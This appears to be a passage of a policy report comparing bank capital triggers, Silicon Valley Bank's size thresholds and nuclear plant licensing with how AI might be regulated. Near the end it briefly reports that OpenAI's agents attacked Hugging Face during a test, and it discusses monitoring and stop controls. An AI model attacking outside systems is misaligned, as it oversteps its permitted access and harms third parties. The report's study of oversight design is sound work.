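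| $12 million | $976 million | $36 million | 3.7% | Undercapitalized |
| $10 million | $966 million | $26 million | 2.7% | Significantly undercapitalized |
| $8 million | $958 million | $18 million | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalized |

Cedar falls from the top category to the bottom after losing only 4.2 per cent of its assets. Its regulator then has 90 days to close it. According to its accounts, Cedar still has $18 million more than it owes, so the insurance fund should lose nothing. The law was supposed to protect the fund in this way, by closing banks while they still have some capital.

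### What happened in the financial crisis

That protection failed. GAO found that 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets. A loss of that size at Cedar would be about $265 million, even though its accounts showed $18 million of capital left. Part of the gap is the cost of selling a failed bank's assets, but much of it comes from loan losses the bank had not yet recorded.

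Few of the other banks recovered. By September 2010, 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, and 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund. Only 30 of the original 569 were open and neither undercapitalized nor on the problem list.

Many banks also declined too fast for the five categories to give much warning. Nearly half of the banks that failed had spent no more than two quarters in the bottom three categories. Of the 270 banks, 108 were already significantly or critically undercapitalized when regulators first applied the law to them, so the mildest step could not help them. Another 25 banks failed without entering the process.

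Regulators seem to have followed the law. A joint review by their inspectors general concluded that they had implemented prompt corrective action appropriately, but that its reliance on capital limited its effectiveness (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011). The capital trigger came too late for the mandatory action to achieve much.

### Why capital falls too late

A bank's capital falls only when the bank records a loss. Before that, borrowers miss payments, and managers may hope the borrowers will catch up. GAO found that at the start of 2006, seriously overdue loans made up 0.7 per cent of assets at banks that eventually failed and 0.5 per cent at healthy banks. By the end of 2007, the shares were 3.2 and 1.0 per cent. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010, so the difference was visible at least a year earlier.

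Regulators had noticed many of the problems. GAO reviewed 252 failed banks and found that more than 80 per cent had been on a regulator's watch list in their last two years. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action other than prompt corrective action until their last 180 days. Regulators acted sooner as the crisis went on, and that share fell to about 22 per cent for later failures.

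Congress had required regulators to act promptly only once a bank's capital was low. They could still wait while a bank had enough capital but its loans were getting worse, which was when acting would have helped most. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and 23 of the 29 experts it surveyed wanted some change to the law. Regulators later raised some of the ratios, such as the minimum for tier 1 risk-based capital, which went from 4 to 6 per cent, but the law still relies on capital.

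Earlier triggers cause more false alarms, but many false alarms can be acceptable if the duty attached to the trigger is light. In GAO's model, an average bank had a 2.8 per cent chance of failing within a year. If its bad loans rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much banks vary, the chance rose to 7.8 per cent. That is a serious warning, but about 12 such banks survive for every one that fails. Closing them all would be absurd, but it might be reasonable to require them all to stop paying dividends for six months or to let examiners inspect their loans.

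### Whether the law did any good

GAO did find one possible benefit. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, it found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower at failed banks that had gone through prompt corrective action than at those that had not. For Cedar, that would save the fund $10 million to $29 million. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and only 25 banks had failed without going through the process.

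The comparison also leaves out what may be the law's main benefit, which is that it encourages banks to hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often do this, but a bank that does this and survives never appears in a study of failed banks. The same problem affects any safety rule that works mainly by deterrence, and nobody seems to have measured this law's deterrent effect.

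Regulators described two other benefits that bear on deferral. State officials often face strong pressure to leave a failing bank open, and the law gives them the authority to close it and a procedure to follow. The 90-day limit also gives the FDIC time to find buyers, who tend to bid more because they can inspect the bank's loans. Customers lose little when their bank closes if another takes over their accounts, but rail passengers had no such replacement.

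Rules that tighten as capital falls work less well for the largest banks. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to receive financial help or extra time.

### Size thresholds and Silicon Valley Bank

A large bank's failure can damage many others, so regulators also impose more duties as a bank grows. After the crisis, Congress required stricter standards for bank groups with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, apply standards to groups with at least $100 billion. That July, the Federal Reserve raised its own threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. In October 2019 it sorted large banks into four categories and gave the lightest duties to the category that Silicon Valley Bank later joined.

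Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. *Key Takeaways*, from the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, records that the bank's assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. The bank put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

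The bank passed $100 billion in average assets in June 2021. The Federal Reserve calculated what the earlier rules would have required of a bank with its profile if Congress and the regulators had not changed them.

| Duty | Under the earlier rules | Under the rules after 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| First capital plan | April 2019 | April 2022 |
| First stress test run by the Federal Reserve | 2020, then every year | 2024, then every two years |
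| The bank's own stress tests of its capital | Twice a year | None |
| Enough liquid assets for a 30-day crisis | The full requirement | A reduced requirement, from late 2023 |
| Counting losses on securities available for sale | Required from 2021 | Optional |

A stress test estimates whether a bank would survive a severe recession. For a bank that crossed the threshold in 2021, the test did not apply until January 2023. The Federal Reserve tested banks in this category only in even-numbered years, so the first test would have been in 2024. Any extra capital requirement based on that test would have taken effect on 1 October 2024, more than three years after the bank crossed the threshold.

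On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed to raise capital. The next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the day after. The two amounts together were about 85 per cent of its deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. beSpacific quotes the Federal Reserve's inspector general as estimating the cost to the insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

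Prompt corrective action had given no warning. At the end of 2022 the bank's main capital ratio was 12.1 per cent, far above the 7 per cent it needed to avoid restrictions on dividends and bonuses. Under the earlier rules it would have had to deduct $1.9 billion from its capital for losses on securities it might sell, but the ratio would still have been 10.4 per cent.

### How fast growth defeats a transition period

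Transition periods suit banks that grow slowly. If a bank's assets multiply by *G* each year and a duty takes *T* years to apply, then by the time it applies the bank has grown to

threshold × *G*^*T*.

With a three-year transition, a bank growing at 5 per cent a year would be about 1.16 times the threshold (1.05^3) when the duty took effect. Silicon Valley Bank grew at about 72 per cent a year from 2019 to 2021, and a bank that kept up that rate for three years would be about five times the threshold. But Silicon Valley Bank stopped growing in 2022 and failed 21 months after it crossed $100 billion.

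Using average assets adds a further delay. If a bank grows steadily at 72 per cent a year, its current assets are already about $121 billion when its four-quarter average reaches $100 billion.

Lawmakers could fix this while keeping transition periods, which give a bank time to hire staff and build systems. For example, a rule could end the transition after two years or when the bank reaches one and a half times the threshold, whichever comes first. A slow-growing bank would still get the full two years. Under this rule, Silicon Valley Bank's transition would have been over by the end of 2021, more than a year before the bank failed.

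### Whether thresholds or supervision mattered more

In the letter introducing the review, the Federal Reserve (2023) calls the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and says its own supervisors did not act forcefully enough. It also blames the weaker rules, but concedes that stricter ones "may not have prevented the firm's failure".

Other analysts put much less weight on the thresholds. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* describes the argument that ordinary supervision, which covers banks of every size, was more likely than the large-bank rules to catch these problems. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* disputes the blame that the review puts on the 2018 law, and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate increases.

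A lot of evidence supports the view that supervision mattered more. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* reports that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, supervisors saw weaknesses in how it handled interest rates, but they issued no formal finding on them until November 2022. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its management, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

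Supervisors also failed to enforce a duty that already applied. From July 2022 the bank had to hold enough liquid assets to survive a 30-day crisis in its own stress test, and it repeatedly fell short. This broke a regulation, and supervisors should have demanded immediate correction, but they accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational". The bank also switched to less cautious assumptions in the test. Earlier that year it had exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk and responded by changing how it modelled its deposits.

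The full liquidity requirement would not have covered the run either. The Federal Reserve estimates that the bank would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets to meet it in February 2023. Customers had withdrawn or were about to withdraw ten times that amount. The better argument for the earlier rules is that they would have exposed the problem sooner. The bank would have fallen short of the full requirement every month from March 2022, a year before it failed, and would have had to publish its liquidity ratio each quarter. It might also have limited its growth or foreign business to avoid the stricter rules, and that could have made it safer.

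The two explanations overlap, because the thresholds also determined how closely supervisors watched the bank. The higher threshold delayed its move to the large-bank supervision team by at least three years. About eight people supervised it before the move and 20 afterwards. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* explains that even then, the bank got fewer examination resources because it was in the lowest category of large banks. The new team also inherited satisfactory ratings from the old one, and found it awkward to downgrade the bank so soon. Supervisors had enough information and authority to act by 2022, so their slowness was probably the more direct cause. But the higher threshold contributed to that slowness by leaving a small team in charge while the bank tripled in size.

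### Plans to raise the thresholds again

Regulators have since proposed lighter rules. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reports that proposals published in March would cut total capital requirements by 5.2 per cent for a group of large banks that includes Silicon Valley Bank's old category. The Federal Reserve's board voted six to one for the proposals. Michael Barr, who had led the review of Silicon Valley Bank, voted against them.

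In October the board's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, announced that supervision would be reorganised into five regions, each with one accountable leader. According to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026), she linked this to a preliminary outside review of the Silicon Valley Bank failure, and said that too many committees had delayed action and made responsibility unclear. She also said that the board would consider raising its dollar thresholds to reflect inflation and economic growth, and adjusting them every five years. Berry (2026) notes in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* that banks would then have to be bigger before tougher standards applied. Bautzer (2026) reported in June, in *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*, that banks had wanted the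 triggers for stricter capital rules to rise with the economy.

Adjusting the thresholds is defensible because a fixed limit of $100 billion covers smaller and smaller banks, in real terms, as prices rise. If the economy grows by 5 per cent a year in cash terms, a threshold that keeps pace rises to about $128 billion after five years. A bank growing as fast as Silicon Valley Bank would reach $128 billion only about five months after reaching $100 billion. The transition periods delayed Silicon Valley Bank's stress test by much longer, so shortening them would do more to catch the next fast-growing bank than keeping the threshold at $100 billion.

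AI thresholds based on computing power need to fall over time rather than rise, because training keeps getting more efficient. A law could lower the limit each year by a published formula, subject to review, so that regulators would not have to win a political argument for each change.

### Lagging triggers and fast growth in AI

Some AI triggers, including serious incidents and benchmark trends, lag in the same way as bank capital. State laws with duties based on the previous year's revenue can also lag. A developer whose revenue grows from $300 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027 would escape the fullest duties throughout 2027.

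An AI law could impose a light mandatory duty at an early trigger and a heavy one at a later trigger. For example, when tests show that a model still in training can guide novices through four of the ten steps, Alder would have to tell the regulator and start building its nerve-agent filter. At seven steps, Alder could not release the model without the filter. If the alarm at four steps proved false, Alder would have done some engineering work that it would probably need for its next model anyway.

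The trigger could also be an unsafe practice, as GAO first suggested for banks. Running a powerful model with tool access and no monitoring, for example, is easy to define, and an inspector can check for it without measuring what the model can do. Such a rule would have applied to OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face, when the company had underestimated its model.

Long transition periods would suit AI developers even less than they suit fast-growing banks. In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, the effective scale of AI training grows ninefold, so a developer with a year to comply could be training a model at nine times that scale by the time its duties began. Developers also need the extra time less, because they can anticipate crossing a compute threshold. A law could require them to have their safeguards ready on the day they cross it.

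## Operating permission and waste disposal at nuclear plants

In the United States, the owner of a new nuclear reactor must prove that it has built the plant correctly before loading any fuel. The rules on radioactive waste are much looser. Reactors have run for decades on a federal promise to dispose of their used fuel later, which the government has been breaking since 1998. California tried to avoid this problem in 1976 by barring new plants until a federally approved means of disposal existed. There still isn't one, and the state has not approved a new plant since.

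### What a combined licence requires

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Before 1989, a company needed a permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC okays fuel loading at new Vogtle unit*. A company could therefore finish a plant and still have to argue for permission to open it. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island finished it in the 1980s but never ran it commercially, because state and county officials refused to take part in its evacuation plan.

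A combined licence covers both construction and operation. It lists in advance every inspection, test and analysis the builder must carry out, and the criteria for passing each one. For example, the builder might have to run a cooling pump and show that it delivers a stated flow. By law, the criteria must be "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance that the owner has built the plant properly and will run it within the rules. The owner may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant meets all the criteria.

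The company can see from the list what it has to prove before it spends the money. The list also helps the regulator, which would otherwise have to judge the plant's safety afresh while a finished reactor worth billions of dollars stood idle.

### Vogtle Unit 3

Unit 3 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, operated by Southern Nuclear, was the first reactor to complete this process, according to the NRC (2022).

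| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2008 | Southern Nuclear applies for a licence |
| February 2012 | The NRC issues the combined licence |
| July 2021 | A special inspection finds faults in the electrical cabling |
| March 2022 | Inspectors accept the company's corrections |
| 29 July 2022 | Southern Nuclear reports that it has completed every item on the list |
| 3 August 2022 | The NRC permits fuel loading and operation |
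| 31 July 2023 | Unit 3 enters commercial service |

The list of required checks for Vogtle Unit 3 originally had 875 items, of which 819 came with the reactor design and 56 were specific to the site. By July 2022 it had 398. The NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* explains that the agency had approved licence changes that altered some items, merged others and removed duplicates. The plant's operator, Southern Nuclear, could ask for a change but could not make one itself, whereas AI developers can usually rewrite their own capability thresholds.

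Southern Nuclear carried out the tests and sent the NRC a notice for each completed item. NRC staff reviewed every notice and rejected any that did not give enough information, but they were checking the company's reasoning, not the equipment. Inspectors independently checked about 37 per cent of the items, chosen mainly for how much an inspection would reveal. NRC inspectors based at the site also read the company's records of problems every day. If new information undermined a completed item, Southern Nuclear had to report it and show that the plant still passed, which it did for three items.

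The NRC rated all but two of the inspectors' 121 findings as having very low safety significance. The other two concerned electrical cables. A reactor has separate sets of safety cables so that a fire or fault in one set does not disable its backup. Inspectors found that Southern Nuclear had not kept the required distance between cables, which was one inch inside some cabinets, and had not promptly noticed or corrected the problem. Many of the supports meant to hold the cabling in place during an earthquake were also faulty. The company concluded that project leaders had not fully applied the quality rules for this work.

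Neither finding corresponded to an item on the test list. Inspectors found the most serious faults by checking the general quality of the work, even though the list was supposed to be sufficient. A regulator that copied only the list would have a much weaker system than the one used at Vogtle.

### What the delay cost

Vogtle's owners had planned to start Unit 3 in 2016, but it started about seven years late. Industrial Info Resources cites a January 2022 estimate of $32 billion to $34 billion for Units 3 and 4 together. If Unit 3 accounted for half of that, and the owners paid 6 per cent interest (an illustrative rate), financing the reactor cost about $83 million a month while it earned nothing.

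The NRC's final decision took five days, which at that rate cost about $14 million. It was quick because staff had been reviewing items throughout construction. The owners then needed almost another year to load the fuel, test the reactor and bring it into service. World Nuclear News' *First new Vogtle unit closing in on October fuel load* reports that they had hoped to finish by the end of March 2023.

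Correcting the cabling also took time and money, but that was part of building the plant as promised. Energy Secretary Chris Wright blamed the project's troubles on bad planning, supply chain problems and the pandemic, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Announces $17.5 Billion in Loans* (2026). His department is lending money for ten more reactors of the same type, so he has a stake in defending the design, but the dates support his account, at least on the final check.

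The financing cost gave the owners a strong reason to finish the tests, and because the tests had no deadline, the owners could not avoid them by letting one pass. However, a regulated utility can often pass such costs on to its customers, so managers may have been under less pressure than one would expect from the figures.

### The federal promise to take the waste

Spent reactor fuel stays dangerously radioactive for many thousands of years. In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress required two disposal sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tiny nuclear waste fee added up to billions* (2014). Utilities signed contracts with the Department of Energy and paid it a fee on the electricity their reactors generated. In return, the department agreed to begin disposing of their spent fuel by 31 January 1998.

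In 1987 Congress chose a single site for nuclear waste, under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S. Has Paid $7.4B to Nuclear Utilities Over Spent Fuel Storage*. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the Obama administration suspended the project. The first Trump administration requested money to revive it in three successive budgets, but Congress refused, and no administration has asked since. The Department of Energy (2025) still included the cost of keeping the empty site secure in its 2026 budget request.

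The missed date did not affect any reactor's permission to operate. The NRC had relied on a forecast that disposal would be available when needed, and it revised the forecast as the date approached. In 1984 it expected a disposal site by 2007 to 2009. In 1990 it moved the date to 2025, and in 2010 it replaced the date with "when necessary". A federal court threw out that finding in 2012, and the NRC stopped issuing new reactor licences and renewals for about two years while it studied what would happen if no site ever opened. It then concluded that plants could store the fuel safely for as long as necessary, and resumed licensing.

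Almost 100,000 metric tons of spent fuel sit at plant sites, and existing reactors should produce another 40,000 before their licences end, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) at Columbia University. Storage has worked well so far. Plants cool the fuel in pools, then move much of it into steel and concrete casks that need little attention. This makes the delay in disposal much less dangerous than it sounds, but also easier to prolong.

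### Who pays for the missed deadline

The utilities sued the government for the cost of storing fuel that it should have taken. The Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) describes where these claims stood on 30 September 2025.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Paid under settlements | $8.9 billion |
| Paid after court judgments | $3.3 billion |
| Total paid | $12.2 billion |
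| Still expected | $38.6 billion to $44.3 billion |

The department expects the total to exceed $50 billion. Its highest estimate was $35.5 billion when payments stood at $7.4 billion. The total grows as reactors run for longer, and even the current estimate assumes that Congress will change the law to allow temporary federal storage and then fund it. The lawsuits also continue, and in September 2026 an appeals court upheld a $145 million award to the owners of three closed plants (Goldberg, 2026, *Fed. Circ. Backs Nuke Plants' Win In DOE Breach Case*).

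Even a penalty this large has not forced the government to act, because the people who could end the delay do not pay it. The money comes from the Judgment Fund, a permanent source for paying claims against the government, so Congress does not vote on each payment and the department loses none of its own budget. In fiscal 2025 the fund paid $1.1 billion in spent-fuel claims, about 20 times the $55 million Congress gave the department's main programme for managing the waste. A senator from Nevada who blocks the disposal site pleases voters at home, while taxpayers across the country share the damages.

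The damages also weaken the utilities' incentive to press for a solution, because they reimburse the cost of storage. In 2014, after the industry sued, the department stopped collecting the disposal fee as well. The fund that utilities paid into holds $51.4 billion in government securities, so a lack of money is not the obstacle.

After failing to collect fuel from the old plants on time, the government protected itself against lawsuits over new ones. The Center on Global Energy Policy reports that when companies were planning new reactors in the 2000s, the department changed its standard contract for them, in effect postponing the date for collecting their fuel and limiting what it would owe if it failed to do so.

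### California's condition on new plants

A 1976 California law barred the state's Energy Commission from approving a new nuclear plant until the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste. The commission had to decide whether this condition was met, and the legislature could overrule a finding that it was. Lawmakers passed the law days before voters rejected Proposition 15, a stricter initiative on nuclear power. Reactors already under construction at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre were exempt.

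Two utilities challenged California's law in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983. They argued that only the federal government may regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear plants. The Court agreed with that principle and wrote that a state ban based on safety would be invalid. But states may still decide whether they need a power plant and whether it makes economic sense. California argued that without permanent disposal, waste could build up until plants had to close or became unpredictably expensive, and the Court accepted this as an economic reason for the law.

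The utilities suspected that the state's real motive was safety. The Court declined to investigate that motive, partly because a state that wanted to stop nuclear construction could do so anyway by refusing permission on economic grounds. It also rejected the argument that the law obstructed Congress's policy of promoting nuclear power, because Congress had not meant to promote it at all costs. All nine justices upheld the law, though two would have let a state ban new plants for safety reasons too.

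The strictest waste condition in the country survived because California defended it as an economic measure. States that want to restrict dangerous AI models could face a similar problem if Congress pre-empts their safety laws, and they might find it harder to justify restricting a model on economic grounds than a power plant.

### Whether the condition was really a ban

California set a condition that has in practice worked as a ban for half a century, mainly because the companies it restricts cannot meet it. A utility cannot open a federal disposal site, so a Californian utility could only lobby Washington. Southern Nuclear, by contrast, could shorten its wait at Vogtle by working faster, since a utility can test its own pumps and move its own cables.

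The condition was still reasonable in 1976. Six years later Congress promised a solution and set a date for it, and Finland has since built a deep repository for spent fuel, so the lawmakers were not asking for the impossible. The law also kept California from putting off the problem as other places did, since the state has no new reactors whose waste is waiting for a site. But it did nothing about the waste from the exempt reactors, and Diablo Canyon is still producing more.

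It is hard to say how many plants the law stopped. San Diego's utility dropped its planned Sundesert plant in 1978 after lawmakers declined to exempt the project. But utilities nationwide had almost stopped ordering reactors by then because of rising costs and slower growth in demand, so California might have built few more plants even without the law.

Other states have relaxed similar laws. Wisconsin repealed its law in 2016, and Kentucky changed its law in 2017 to accept a plan for storing the waste safely instead of a means of permanent disposal. Kentucky's requirement is weaker, but a company can meet it on its own. A stricter version could also make the owner pay in advance for storage over the plant's life, so that the money would be available if the federal government never collected the fuel.

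Like California's law, some AI licensing proposals would withhold permission until somebody invents an adequate safeguard. AI developers are in a better position than the utilities to meet this condition, since they can do much of the research themselves. The condition would work best if it also named an official who had to judge the evidence by a set date. Otherwise, a developer could finish the work and still wait years for a decision.

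### Changes to nuclear licensing in 2025 and 2026

President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. The agency's largest response, described in Power Magazine, is a 2026 proposal that combines 17 measures, including a new legal definition of construction and changes to quality assurance. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in an agency announcement that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

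None of this removes the final check. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to find that a plant built under a combined licence has met its criteria before it operates, and the agency cannot repeal an act of Congress. The proposals would instead change the work that comes before the finding:

- **Quality assurance.** The NRC would add a shorter set of criteria for nuclear plants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*.
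- **Changes without review.** Owners could change some of their methods without asking the NRC first, if they had an acceptable programme for checking the new ones.
- **Hearings.** Nuclear News' *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026) reports on a plan to speed up hearings when somebody contests an application. The NRC (2026) also proposed to streamline the hearings that the law requires even when nobody objects.
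- **Evidence from other agencies.** An applicant could rely on a reactor demonstration that the Department of Energy or the Department of War had already tested, as the NRC explains.

The quality assurance proposal matters most for a plant like Vogtle, because both serious findings there were violations of the existing quality criteria. The shorter version may work just as well if it still requires builders to find and correct faulty work promptly. If it doesn't, inspectors would have less authority over the kind of fault that the test list missed.

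Using another agency's tests could save the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from repeating a lot of work, but its decisions would then depend on how strict that agency was. The Energy Communities Alliance reports that the Department of Energy set up a pilot programme to have at least three reactors sustain a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. An agency with a public target for starting reactors has a reason to be lenient when it tests them. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

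The NRC has also proposed expiry dates for several rules it considers obsolete, including one that requires designers to assess the effect of an aircraft crash, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*. Expiry dates help clear out outdated rules, but a safeguard can also lapse because nobody acted in time to keep it.

Not all the changes were in force by autumn 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed a rule on the agency's procedures as complete by 1 September and others as still in progress.

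There is a good case for faster licensing. According to Power Magazine's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC's Approval to Begin Operation*, the NRC took almost four years to license Vogtle, and much of that work would not need repeating for another reactor of the same design. The ten reactors that the government is now helping to finance share Vogtle's design, which was the source of more than nine-tenths of the original test items. But construction took more than ten years, so even instant licence approval would have cut the time from application to permission to load fuel by less than a third. The ten reactors will also produce waste for which there is still no disposal site.

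### What an AI regulator could copy

A test list like Vogtle's depends on decades of experience with how reactors fail. Engineers broadly agree on how far apart cables should be and how much water a pump must deliver. Nobody can yet write a list of tests sufficient to show that a frontier AI model is safe, and OpenAI acknowledged this when it called full safety cases for training an aspiration.

A partial list is possible, though, if it covers safeguards and leaves the model's abilities to other tests. For example, an inspector could test OpenAI's 35-second stop control as easily as a nuclear plant's pump. Inspectors would also need to look for careless work that the list doesn't cover, as at Vogtle.

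The NRC could station inspectors at Vogtle because the reactor would stay in one place. A developer can train a model in several data centres and copy the finished weights to many more within hours. Inspectors could still examine training sites, but permission for one site would do little to ensure safety if the developer could run the same model at another with weaker controls. An AI licence would therefore have to apply to every copy of the model.

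Speed is the hardest difference to deal with. Inspectors had more than ten years to examine about 150 targeted items at Vogtle, or a little over one a month. To examine as many during the 100-day training run in the earlier Alder example, inspectors would have to complete three every two days. A regulator could save time by approving a developer's data centres and monitoring systems once and checking only what had changed for each new model, much as the NRC can reuse the tests for a standard reactor design.

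A reactor cannot have a nuclear accident before the owner loads the fuel, so the final check can take place just before then. For an AI model, a check at release would be too late, because a model can do harm earlier, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. A closer equivalent to loading fuel is the first time a developer lets a powerful model run code or use tools on a system that could reach the internet. The developer chooses when to do this, an inspector can verify that it has not happened yet, and the safeguards could be listed before training begins.
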